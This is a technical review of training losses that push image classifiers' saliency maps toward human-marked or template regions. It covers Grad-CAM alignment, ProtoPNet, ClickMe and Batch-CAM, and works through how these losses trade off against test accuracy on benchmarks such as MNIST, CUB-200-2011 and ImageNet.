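# Accuracy trade-offs of interpretability-promoting training losses for image classifiers

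## What the losses change and how accuracy is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and gives a probability to each class on a fixed list, such as 200 species of bird. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss, a number computed from its outputs on a set of labelled pictures. The loss usually depends only on the network's answers. Some researchers add an interpretability loss, a second term that depends on how the network arrives at its answers, in the hope of making those answers easier to explain.

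Take a classifier of bird photographs. If most of the sparrows in the training pictures sit on branches, bark is a good clue to "sparrow", and a network can score well by relying on it. One remedy is to penalise the network during training whenever the pixels behind its answer lie outside the bird. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) applies a penalty of this kind to Waterbirds, a dataset of birds against land and water backgrounds. The target region comes from a separate model that matches images with text, prompted with phrases like "a photo of a bird". (When the task is to classify the scenery instead, the prompts become phrases like "a photo of a landscape". The penalty enforces whatever region it gets.)

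Another remedy is to make the network base its answer on comparisons with known birds. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a new photograph with part prototypes, learned feature vectors that each represent a typical part of some species. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best-matching patch scored 3.954 against the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The network's answer is a weighted sum of such scores.

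### Features and cross-entropy

Most image classifiers consist of a backbone and a head. The backbone, usually pretrained on a large collection of other images, turns the picture into features, and the head turns the features into one score per class. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) writes this as f(x) = h(φ(x)), where φ is the backbone and h the head. The features form a stack of small grids called feature maps, each with high values wherever some visual pattern occurs in the picture. In ProtoPNet, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 128, 256 or 512 feature maps, each a 7 × 7 grid. A typical head averages each map over the grid and takes a weighted sum of the averages for each class.

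A function called softmax turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, is then the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log p_{b,y_b}$$

Here B is the number of training images in the batch and y_b is the correct class of image b. If the classifier gives the correct species a probability of 0.9, the loss for that image is 0.105. The loss rises to 0.693 at a probability of 0.5 and to 2.303 at 0.1.

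Accuracy is a cruder measure than cross-entropy. It is the share of test images, which are not used in training, for which the model gives the correct class the highest probability (papers call this top-1 accuracy). With 200 species to choose from, a probability of 0.4 is enough as long as no other species gets more. Cross-entropy can therefore change noticeably while accuracy stays the same. Training minimises cross-entropy because accuracy changes in jumps, one image at a time, and so has no slope for an optimiser to follow.

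### Grad-CAM

A saliency map is a heat map over an image showing which regions most affected the model's output. An attention-alignment loss penalises differences between this map and a target, so the map must be differentiable and take little compute to produce at every training step. The usual choice is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016).

Write y^c for the score of class c before softmax, and A^k for the k-th feature map of the chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one. The gradient of y^c with respect to one cell of A^k is the rate at which the class score rises as the value in that cell rises. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all Z cells of the map, which gives the map a single weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

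$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues use it because negative cells probably belong to other classes, and without it their maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question.

A tiny case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the layer has two feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid, the first responding to feathers and the second to bark:

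$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\4&8\end{pmatrix}$$

Let the gradients of the sparrow score be 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 over the cells of the feather map, which average 0.5, and −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4 over the bark map, which average −0.25. Then

$$0.5\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.5\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

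The evidence for "sparrow" sits in the top row, most of it on the left.

Real maps are coarse too. Selvaraju and colleagues got maps of 14 × 14 cells from the older networks VGG and AlexNet. In *Batch-CAM*, Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli (2025) found that their deeper networks produced only 3 × 3 maps from 28 × 28 pixel images. These were too small for detailed inspection, so they enlarged the images to 112 × 112 and trained again. A loss that acts on a 3 × 3 map can only roughly control where the evidence comes from.

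### The composite loss

Nearly all the methods share one form:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{interp}}$$

The loss weight λ sets the strength of the interpretability loss, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. Some papers, including Ignesti et al., also weight the classification loss, but only the ratio of the two weights affects where the minimum lies.

*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) computes the Grad-CAM map of the correct class on a scale from 0 to 1. Its interpretability loss is the mean of the map outside a mask marking the object minus the mean inside it. In the tiny example, if we divide the map by its largest value and the bird fills only the top-left cell, the mean inside is 1, the mean outside is 0.25/3 = 0.083, and the loss is −0.917. A second network whose map has zeros in the top row and 0.25 and 1 in the bottom row, where the branch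 is, has a loss of 0.417 − 0 = 0.417. If both networks give "sparrow" a probability of 0.8, both have a cross-entropy of 0.223 and count as correct. With λ = 0.5, their total losses are −0.235 and 0.431, and training will move the second network's parameters towards a map like the first's.

An interpretability loss can raise or lower test accuracy, so the direction of the change has to be measured. The parameters that minimise the total loss cannot have a lower cross-entropy on the training images than those that minimise cross-entropy alone, which is a reason to expect lower accuracy. But accuracy is measured on new images, where a network that relies on bark may do worse than one that relies on feathers. When Hundal and colleagues trained six networks on three datasets with and without their loss, mean test accuracy was higher with it in 16 of the 18 pairs, and the largest fall was 2.6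 points.

### A new loss, a new layer or a new head

Papers on interpretable classifiers often report three different interventions in one accuracy table, but only one of them tests the effect of a loss.

Adding a loss changes how a network is trained but keeps its architecture the same. Hundal and colleagues and Ignesti and colleagues each use the same layers and number of parameters as their baseline, and the trained classifier computes its predictions in the same way. If the two training runs are otherwise identical, a difference in accuracy comes from the loss or from random variation between runs.

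Changing the architecture can also affect accuracy, because a prototype layer puts new operations between the features and the class scores. ProtoPNet adds both a new layer and extra loss terms, so the accuracy gap between it and an ordinary network with the same backbone mixes the effects of both. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the architectural effect can be, because it trains a prototype network with cross-entropy alone. Its design makes feature maps compete at every location, keeps only the strongest location of each map, and compares the result with fixed, mutually perpendicular class directions. On CUB-200-2011, a standard set of bird photographs, an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny network reached 84.2% accuracy. Adding the competition and the strongest-location rule, but not the fixed directions and the extra projection layer they require, lowered accuracy to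 54.6%. The full design reached 85.6%, 31 points higher than this partial version.

The same confusion is possible with saliency maps. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, works only on networks that average their feature maps immediately before the final classification layer, so other networks must be rebuilt to use it. Grad-CAM doesn't require this change. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, the original VGG-16 had an error of 30.38% on ImageNet, and the version rebuilt for CAM had an error of 33.40%.

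Replacing the head on a frozen backbone leaves the features unchanged. Janusz and colleagues learn a codebook of typical feature vectors and train a new head on the similarities between an image's features and the codebook. They fit the codebook with an extra loss, but block its gradient from reaching the backbone, and they train the head with plain cross-entropy. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.6% on CUB-200-2011 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, and from 80.85% to 77.86% on ImageNet with ResNet-50. These gaps measure how much useful information in the existing features the new head fails to use, not how accuracy changes when an interpretability loss alters the features themselves.

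### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from five datasets. The table shows how many test images equal one percentage point of accuracy on each, which is often the quickest way to judge a reported difference.

| Benchmark | Content | Classes | Test images | Images in one point | Typical current accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothes, shoes and bags | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 95% |
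| CUB-200-2011 | bird species | 200 | 5,794 | 58 | 84–89% |
| Stanford Cars | car models | 196 | 8,041 | 80 | 88–94% |
| ImageNet | objects and animals | 1,000 | 50,000 | 500 | 81–88% |

The figures for digits and clothes are the cross-entropy baselines of Ignesti and colleagues. For birds and cars, the lower figures are the ConvNeXt-Tiny baselines of Carretero and colleagues, and the higher ones come from *Carve VFM* (2026), which puts a linear classifier on a frozen DINOv3 backbone of ordinary size. Much of the gap between the lower and higher figures comes from the training recipe. Janusz and colleagues report 88.4% on CUB-200-2011 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, 4.2 points above the figure Carretero and colleagues give for a network of the same name. Most interpretability losses are supposed to lower accuracy by less than that.

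Researchers use ImageNet's official validation set of 50,000 images as a test set. When they also use it to choose settings, the reported accuracy is slightly inflated. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), for instance, tries several learning rates and reports the best accuracy.

Accuracy on MNIST has almost no room to improve. In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) noted that networks had passed 99.7% on it, and they offered a dataset of clothing images as a harder replacement in the same format. A network with 99.71% accuracy misclassifies 29 of the 10,000 test images, so adding an interpretability loss could lower its accuracy by many points but cannot raise it by even one. At the original image size, the best result of Ignesti and colleagues was 99.72% against a baseline of 99.71%, a difference of one test image.

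The datasets also differ in their backgrounds and in the number of training images per class. Xiao and colleagues made their pictures from product photographs on a plain background, trimmed the edges and centred each item, so there are no background objects for a network to rely on. They supply 6,000 training images per class. CUB-200-2011 has about 30 per species, according to the split in *Collaborative Low-Rank Adaptation for Pre-Trained Vision Transformers* (2025), and its birds sit among leaves, water and feeders. It also comes with outlines of the birds in its test images, so a researcher can check whether a saliency map falls on the bird, although *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) notes that two of the outlines are empty.

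### Three questions to put to a result

Ignesti and colleagues report that ResNet-18's measured accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 94.82% to 94.99% when they added their loss. That is 17 more images classified correctly out of 10,000.

The change may be due to chance. A different set of 10,000 images, or a second training run with different random choices, would have given somewhat different percentages. The 94.99% is also the best result among six variants of the loss, and the best of six tends to look good even when none of the variants affects accuracy.

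An accuracy difference of a fraction of a point on centred images of clothes is weak evidence about harder images, such as photographs of birds. Ignesti and colleagues train saliency maps to match a class-average template, the pixel average of all the images in a class, and warn that it may become a meaningless blur when objects vary in pose and scale. Even an ordinary classifier can lose far more than a fraction of a point when the test images change. In *DINOv3* (2025), a linear classifier on the largest frozen backbone scores 88.4% on ImageNet's validation images, 81.4% on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of pictures of the same classes, and 79.0% on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately difficult photographs.

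## Aligning attention with regions marked by people

The most direct way to get a target for a saliency map is to ask a person which part of the image matters. They can mark it with a box, an outline or mouse clicks, or an expert's gaze can be recorded. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced this idea for neural networks. The best-known results come from the following seven years and used networks that are now old. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have mostly looked for cheaper ways to obtain masks, and their accuracy results are mixed.

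### One training step

The network first classifies a batch of images, and the training program computes the cross-entropy from the class scores. The program then computes a saliency map for the correct class of each image. With Grad-CAM, this takes a backward pass from the class score to the chosen layer. The program resizes the human-drawn mask to the map's grid, measures the mismatch between the two, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the cross-entropy. A final backward pass computes the gradient of the total loss with respect to the parameters, and the optimiser uses it to update them.

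Images without a mask contribute only cross-entropy, so a partly annotated dataset will do, and the trained network needs no masks at all.

### Second derivatives

The final backward pass computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each parameter. When the map consists of derivatives, the program has to compute second derivatives.

In a network with one input pixel x, two parameters u and v, and class score y = vux, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel is vu. If a person marks the pixel as irrelevant, the penalty is (vu)², and its derivative with respect to u is 2uv². The software must record the first backward pass and backpropagate through it to compute this derivative. If it treated vu as a constant, the derivative would be zero and the penalty would not affect training.

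Grad-CAM is different, because it multiplies gradient weights by feature maps. By the product rule, for any parameter θ,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\sum_k w_k A^k=\sum_k w_k\frac{\partial A^k}{\partial\theta}+\sum_k A^k\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial\theta}$$

The second sum contains second derivatives of the class score, since each w_k is an average of first derivatives. Treating the weights w_k as constants removes that sum. The training step then takes less computation and the loss still works, but training can reduce saliency in fewer ways. Suppose a classifier uses bark as evidence for "sparrow". With the full loss, training can reduce the saliency on the branch by weakening the bark feature map there or by lowering the weight that the sparrow score gives to bark. With constant weights, it can only weaken the feature map, which other species' scores may depend on.

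The difference is small in some common networks. If the head averages the last feature maps and takes a weighted sum, as in a ResNet, then w_k is the head's weight for feature k divided by the number of cells. Treating w_k as a constant only stops the interpretability loss from adjusting the head, which cross-entropy still trains.

The extra memory and training time are usually manageable. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, penalised input gradients in a VGG16 network. At a batch size of 32, memory use rose from 10 to 14 GB and the time per epoch from 140 to 150 seconds. They also computed the loss in full 32-bit precision to avoid numerical failures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that a related penalty, on the network's sensitivity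 to one direction in its feature space, increased epoch time by about 10% to 100%, depending on the depth of the layer.

Moving the loss to a deeper layer saves time because the backward pass that produces the map is shorter. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023), a broad comparison of attention-alignment losses, found that guiding an intermediate layer instead of the input made training 1.7 times faster and improved the input-level maps about as much as guiding the input did.

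### What each loss rewards

Ross and colleagues penalise input gradients wherever a person has marked the picture as irrelevant:

$$L_{\mathrm{interp}}=\sum_n\sum_d\Big(R_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log p_{nk}\Big)^2$$

R_nd is 1 if pixel d of image n is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_nk is the probability of class k for image n. The loss shrinks gradients at irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging them at relevant ones, because gradients are often small even at relevant pixels when the network is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

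Most later losses compare a mask with a map from Grad-CAM or a similar method, but they differ in the shape of map they favour. As an example, a box covers the left column of a 2 × 2 map, with a bird's head in the top-left cell and only leaves in the bottom-left cell. One network has a "head" map, with 1 on the head, 0.25 on the leaves and 0 elsewhere. Another has a "whole box" map, with 1 in both left cells and 0.25 in the top-right cell. In the table, m_i and s_i are the values of the mask and map at cell i, N is the number of cells, and lower values are better.

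| Loss | Formula | Head | Whole box |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lvert m_i-s_i\rvert$ | 0.188 | 0.063 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | $-\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_i m_i\log s_i$ | 0.693 | 0 |
| Mean outside minus mean inside | $\bar s_{\mathrm{out}}-\bar s_{\mathrm{in}}$ | −0.625 | −0.875 |
| Squared saliency outside | $\sum_i(1-m_i)s_i^2$ | 0 | 0.063 |
| Energy | $-\sum_i m_i s_i\,/\sum_i s_i$ | −1 | −0.889 |

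The first three losses, the last of which is by Hundal and colleagues, are lower for the map that spreads over the leaves. They train the network to treat everything in the box as evidence, and a box nearly always contains some background. Per-pixel cross-entropy also excludes everything outside the box, so it would still be 0 if the top-right cell held a 1. The Energy loss and the squared penalty, which generalises the one by Ross and colleagues, are lower for the map on the head. The Energy loss is minus the share of the saliency that falls inside the box, so it doesn't depend on where in the box the saliency falls.

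Rao and colleagues compared all of these except the third on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday scenes with several objects per picture. They measured classification by the F1 score, which combines the share of true labels that the network predicts with the share of its predicted labels that are correct. At a given F1 score, the Energy loss put the largest share of saliency inside the boxes, and the L1 loss gave the best overlap between the map and the whole box. Enlarging the training boxes by up to 50% hardly changed results with the Energy loss but made results with the L1 loss markedly worse.

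Not all recent work uses the Energy loss. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses binary cross-entropy between the Grad-CAM map and the mask. This penalises dim cells inside the mask as well as bright cells outside it, so it also rewards maps that fill the mask. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps with boxes drawn by experts, tests four loss weights, and computes the loss from only the top half of the map's values.

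### Misleading backgrounds and small training sets

The clearest accuracy gains come from data with a planted false clue. Ross and colleagues made Decoy MNIST, a version of MNIST in which each digit has a 4 × 4 grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Their small fully connected network reached 96% test accuracy on ordinary MNIST but 55% on Decoy MNIST, where its training accuracy was 99.6%. When they penalised gradients inside the squares, test accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST.

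This experiment is close to the best case for an attention-alignment loss, because the mask marked the false clue exactly and covered almost nothing useful, and the clue failed completely at test time. The experiment doesn't measure how the penalty would affect accuracy on clean digits.

On photographs, the accuracy gain seems to depend on how misleading the background is. Nagano and colleagues used training pictures whose backgrounds had been altered by an image generator, which gave them a mask of the unaltered object without human work. They penalised the input gradients in the altered area of each picture. Accuracy on CUB-200-2011 rose from 71.7% to 72.0%, or about 17 more birds classified correctly. On iWildCam, which tests animal recognition in photographs from unfamiliar places, it rose from 83.5% to 84.4%, and the gain was around ten times as large on Waterbirds, where the backgrounds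 are misleading by design.

Regions marked by people can also help when training images are few, because many rules fit a small dataset and the mask excludes some of them. Ross and colleagues built 5 × 5 colour images in which two rules gave the right class, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. With labels alone, their network needed almost 10,000 images to reach 95% accuracy. It needed fewer than 100 when they penalised reliance on every pixel except the corners. But when they penalised reliance on the corners, leaving only the harder top-row rule, accuracy was lower than with labels alone until the training set was large enough. A mask can therefore reduce accuracy even when the region it leaves open is sufficient for the task.

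The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues did less well in a later test on small datasets. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) trained 30 networks per setting on drawings of triangles, schematic foxes and cats, and photographs of two similar bird species. The penalty rarely beat training on labels alone. Tao and Shokri point out that the gradients of the label loss and the penalty can point in opposite directions, so the updates partly cancel. Their own method, which alternates between the two objectives instead of adding them, did raise accuracy. Their networks had only two or three convolutional layers, so the result may not carry over to a large pretrained backbone.

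### ClickMe

*Learning What and Where to Attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) is the largest human-annotation study here and the most encouraging about accuracy. Its annotations come from 1,235 people who played an online game called ClickMe. Each player saw an ImageNet picture with its class name and painted over the parts most useful for recognising it, while a neural network tried to name the object from those parts alone. The game produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 images. For animals, players mostly painted the face.

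Linsley and colleagues supervised a different kind of map from Grad-CAM. They added an attention module to six layers of a ResNet-50. The module computes a volume of numbers in the forward pass and multiplies the features by it. Their loss compares the size of these numbers at each location with the click map, after scaling both to unit length:

$$L_{\mathrm{interp}}=\sum_{l}\left\lVert\frac{R^l}{\lVert R^l\rVert_2}-\frac{A^l}{\lVert A^l\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

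Here R^l is the click map resized for layer l, and A^l is the module's attention map. Neither contains a gradient, so training needs no second derivatives.

To choose λ, they trained five models at each value for 100 epochs and kept the parameters with the best validation accuracy. They measured the models' agreement with people as a percentage of the agreement between two players, whose maps of the same image had an average rank correlation of 0.58. Agreement rose from 62.96% without the loss to 87.62% at λ = 6, and classification accuracy also rose. Even maps of two unrelated images had a correlation of 0.18, or 31% on this scale.

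On 17,581 test images, the loss raised accuracy from 46.1% to 50.7%, or by about 810 images. The gain is far larger than chance in the choice of test images would produce, but the test table gives only one figure per network and doesn't show how much results vary between runs. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 36.3%, so most of the final network's gain over it comes from the attention module rather than the loss.

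These accuracies are low because the networks started from random parameters and trained on only part of ImageNet. When Linsley and colleagues trained on the full set, with click maps for about 16% of the images, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.8%, a smaller gain of 1.1 points. Either the larger number of labels or the smaller share of images with maps could explain why the gain shrank.

### Lost context and bad masks

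Rao and colleagues usually found a trade-off between F1 and the share of saliency inside the boxes. Their explanation is that when test images resemble the training images, background clues that worked in training still work in the test, so a loss that discourages their use removes useful information. There were exceptions, such as one type of network that gained 1.4 points of F1 while its share of saliency inside the boxes rose by 7.2 points.

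Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, found a similar trade-off with bird photographs and the gaze of bird experts. They altered each training picture slightly in the direction that most increased the loss, mainly in places the experts had ignored, rather than penalising gradients directly. A network that learns to withstand such changes has small gradients in those places. As they strengthened the changes, the overlap between the top 5% of the saliency map and the gaze map rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. At the weakest setting, overlap rose by 1.7 points and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. The experts often looked at one part of the bird, such as the head, so the loss also discouraged the network from using informative plumage elsewhere.

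Supervising attention with coarse masks can result in lower accuracy than not supervising it at all. In a control experiment, Linsley and colleagues replaced each click map with the smallest rectangle that contained it. Test accuracy was 41.9%, 4.2 points lower than without attention supervision and 8.9 points lower than with the original maps. With the full ImageNet training set, the rectangles made almost no difference.

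Automatic masks can mark the wrong thing altogether. Hong and colleagues took masks from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network that receives no information about which object matters. Accuracy with these masks was lower than without guidance on all four datasets of the VLCS benchmark, by 0.1, 2.7, 0.2 and 2.1 points, although their text describes the masks as an improvement. They also tried using each pixel's brightness as the target, which has no particular connection with the object. Accuracy was higher with this target than with the segmentation masks on all four datasets. Studies that credit an accuracy gain to human regions should include a similar control, with the same loss and an uninformative mask.

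Small errors at the edge of a good mask matter much less. When Nagano and colleagues enlarged or shrank their object regions by up to 30%, accuracy on birds fell by at most 0.6 points.

### The price of annotation

Tao and Shokri put the price of a label from an online worker at 1.2 cents and that of a box at 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs as much as four images with only labels. If every image gets a box, the boxes save annotation money only when they cut the number of images needed by more than a factor of four. Tao and Shokri report that their own method cuts it at least threefold and sometimes tenfold, so boxes may or may not save money. Boxes are more attractive when new images are scarce, as with rare diseases, but the annotator may then have to be an expert, who costs more.

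Annotating only some of the training images is often enough. Rao and colleagues used boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 pictures) and raised the share of saliency inside the boxes by up to 23 points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked nearly as well as boxes on all of them.

### Whether the network uses the marked region

An attention-alignment loss trains the attention map, which only summarizes what the network does. Training may improve the map while the network still uses the background.

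An image classifier can use the background without its Grad-CAM map showing this, in at least two ways. First, each cell of a deep layer draws on a wide area of the picture, so a cell over a bird can carry information about the bark of a nearby branch. The map will then highlight the bird even if the evidence is bark. Second, the background can change the scores of other classes. Suppose that the sparrow score depends only on feathers, but that bark lowers the scores of all other species. Bark still raises the probability of "sparrow", but the sparrow map doesn't show it.

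*Divisive Decisions* (2025) addresses the rival-class problem in two-class tasks by supervising the difference between the two classes' maps. On test data similar to the training data, this did no better than ordinary saliency-guided training. It helped on one task with unfamiliar data, detecting synthetic faces, where it raised the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.602 to 0.651.

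Ross and colleagues argue that input gradients are necessarily faithful because they are the exact slope of the network's output. But a slope describes only small changes, and replacing the whole background is a large one. They also acknowledge that the gradient can be zero far from the point where the network would change its answer. Rao and colleagues offer an alternative in B-cos networks, whose architecture allows each score to be broken down exactly into contributions from pixels. This removes the doubt about whether the map is faithful, but the change of architecture has its own effect on accuracy.

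Tao and Shokri distrust saliency maps more generally, because many popular kinds have failed basic checks of whether they depend on the network at all. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reply that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed those checks. This only partly answers the objection, because the checks were done on ordinary networks that had not been trained to produce good-looking maps.

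Changing the image is a stronger test of what a network relies on than inspecting its saliency map. Decoy MNIST does this by randomizing the shades of the grey squares in its test images. If the penalty had only hidden the network's reliance on the squares, the random shades would still have misled it, and accuracy would have stayed near 55%. Tao and Shokri cut vertical slices out of their test triangles, which left pentagons pointing the same way. A network that had learned the marked rule, the position of the tip relative to the base, should still classify them correctly. After training on 100 triangles, networks trained with labels alone classified 67.3% of the pentagons correctly, compared with 60.5% for those trained with the gradient penalty and 85.5% for those trained with the alternating method.

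Another test is to delete the highlighted region. If the network uses that region, the probability of its answer should fall sharply. On LabelMe, one of the VLCS datasets, Hong and colleagues measured a fall of 15.7 points without guidance and 7.1 points after they aligned the maps with segmentation masks, so the highlighted regions mattered less after alignment. On the other three datasets, the fall changed by less than 1.5 points. ClickMe has no comparable test. Its evidence about attention consists of maps, such as those for 2,055 COCO photographs, where the loss raised the overlap between the network's attention and the objects' outlines from 0.03 to 0.26.

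## Aligning attention without human annotation

Most image datasets have class labels but no marked regions, so researchers have looked for attention targets that need no human marking. One option is to take the regions from another network. *Learning To Focus* (2026) does this for medical images, using masks from a pretrained, text-prompted segmentation model.

Other methods use only the training images and the classifier itself. They train towards the average picture of a class, the classifier's own map for a flipped or cropped copy of the image, or a prediction that stays the same when unimportant pixels change. These targets contain no outside information about which region should matter, so the loss can't directly correct a classifier that relies on the background. For example, if a network recognises sparrows by the branch, its map can follow the branch perfectly across copies of a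 photograph. Such a loss may still raise accuracy by discouraging overfitting.

### Batch-CAM and the class-average template

In Batch-CAM, Ignesti and colleagues compute the template of each class c once, before training starts, from its N_c images:

$$P_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}x_i$$

The average of the sevens in MNIST is a blurred seven, so a Grad-CAM map that matches this average highlights the strokes of a typical seven as the evidence for "seven".

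The per-image version computes one map for each training image, rescales it to the range 0 to 1, and penalises its distance d(M_i, P_c) from the template of the image's true class. The published algorithm computes the map for the class that the network predicts, so when the network mistakes a seven for a one, the loss pushes its map for "one" towards the template for "seven".

The batch version computes one map per class. For the n_c images of class c in a batch, it averages the feature maps and the gradients separately, and then applies the usual Grad-CAM steps to the averages:

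$$\bar A_k^c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_i A_{i,k},\qquad \bar G_k^c=\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_i\frac{\partial y_i^c}{\partial A_{i,k}}$$

$$\bar w_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}(\bar G_k^c)_{uv},\qquad \bar M^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\bar w_k^c\,\bar A_k^c\Big)$$

The interpretability loss is the sum of d(M̄^c, P_c) over the classes present in the batch.

The batch version is much more permissive because it lets maps differ from image to image as long as their average matches the template. Suppose a template has two cells with values 0.5 and 0.5, and two images of the class have maps (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each map has a mean squared distance of 0.25 from the template, but their average matches it exactly. The average would be the same if the two images swapped maps, so the loss can be zero while both maps highlight the wrong place.

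Ignesti and colleagues tried three distances. L1 is based on absolute differences between map and template, and L2 on squared differences, which makes one large mismatch cost more than several small ones. The third is 1 − SSIM, where SSIM, the structural similarity index, is a product of three terms that compare the two images' mean brightness, contrast and pattern:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\left(\frac{C_1+2\,m_M m_P}{C_1+m_M^2+m_P^2}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{C_2+2\,s_M s_P}{C_2+s_M^2+s_P^2}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{C_3+s_{MP}}{C_3+s_M s_P}\right)^{\gamma}$$

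Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the pixels in the map M or the template P, and s_MP is the covariance of M and P. The constants C prevent division by zero, and the exponents weight the terms. The last term is close to a correlation, so it depends on where the bright areas are and very little on how bright they are.

### Batch-CAM's accuracy

Ignesti and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, ResNet18 and ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They trained each network with plain cross-entropy and with all six combinations of the two loss versions and three distances. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best result in each column in bold.

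| Training | CNN, MNIST | ResNet18, MNIST | ConvNeXt, MNIST | CNN, Fashion | ResNet18, Fashion | ConvNeXt, Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 98.92 | 99.61 | 99.71 | 91.14 | 94.82 | **94.79** |
| Per-image, L1 | 98.75 | 99.57 | 99.47 | 90.85 | 94.81 | 94.43 |
| Per-image, L2 | 98.95 | 99.61 | 99.63 | 90.99 | 94.72 | 94.77 |
| Per-image, SSIM | 98.89 | 99.58 | 99.66 | 90.91 | 94.98 | 94.52 |
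| Batch, L1 | **99.00** | 99.49 | **99.72** | **91.32** | 94.76 | 94.59 |
| Batch, L2 | 98.87 | **99.65** | 99.68 | 91.26 | **94.99** | 94.36 |
| Batch, SSIM | 98.72 | 99.57 | 99.70 | 90.94 | 94.87 | 94.45 |

The bold figures make Batch-CAM look better than it is, because each column compares six versions of it with the baseline. At least one version beats the baseline in five of the six columns, but of the 36 runs with an interpretability loss, nine were more accurate than their baseline, one tied and 26 were less accurate. The average change was −0.08 percentage points, or eight more errors in 10,000 images, and the largest fall was 0.43 points. No condition beat the baseline on average across the columns, though the batch version with L1 came within 0.02 points.

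In October 2025, Ignesti and colleagues reported that Batch-CAM consistently improved accuracy. In a later revision, they describe accuracy only as competitive. The table supports the revised claim, at least for these two easy datasets. Neither version includes repeated runs or a significance test. The original summary table lists only the most accurate condition for each network and dataset, and doesn't show whether that condition was chosen using validation or test images.

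The retraining on images enlarged to 112 × 112 pixels doesn't settle the matter, because there was no cross-entropy run at this size. ConvNeXt reached 99.74% on MNIST and 95.01% on Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet18 reached 99.71% and 94.99%. Ignesti and colleagues say they retrained each network with its best method. For ResNet18 that was the batch loss with L2, yet they list the retrained network under L1, which had come last on MNIST. With the same L1 loss, enlarging the images raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 0.42 points. That is more than double the largest gain over a baseline in the table above, so image size may matter more than the loss.

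They also report shorter training and inference times than those of their own earlier code, which ran a separate backward pass for every image, but they give no timings. Inference cannot be faster than the baseline's, because the loss is used only in training.

### Digits stay in place and animals don't

A class average makes sense as a target when the object is always in about the same position. For example, if a vertical stroke in a strip of five cells falls in the middle cell in 80% of images and in each neighbouring cell in 10%, the template is (0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0). A map with all its saliency in the middle cell has a mean squared distance of 0.012 from this template, compared with 0.332 for a map with all its saliency in the first cell, so the loss strongly favours the stroke's usual position.

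If the strip instead shows an animal whose head is equally likely to be in any of the five cells, the template is 0.2 everywhere. A map with all its saliency on one cell then has a distance of 0.16, whether or not that cell contains the head. The loss no longer depends on whether the saliency is on the animal. It favours spreading the saliency out, because a map with one cell at 1, one at 0 and the rest at 0.2 has a lower distance of 0.136.

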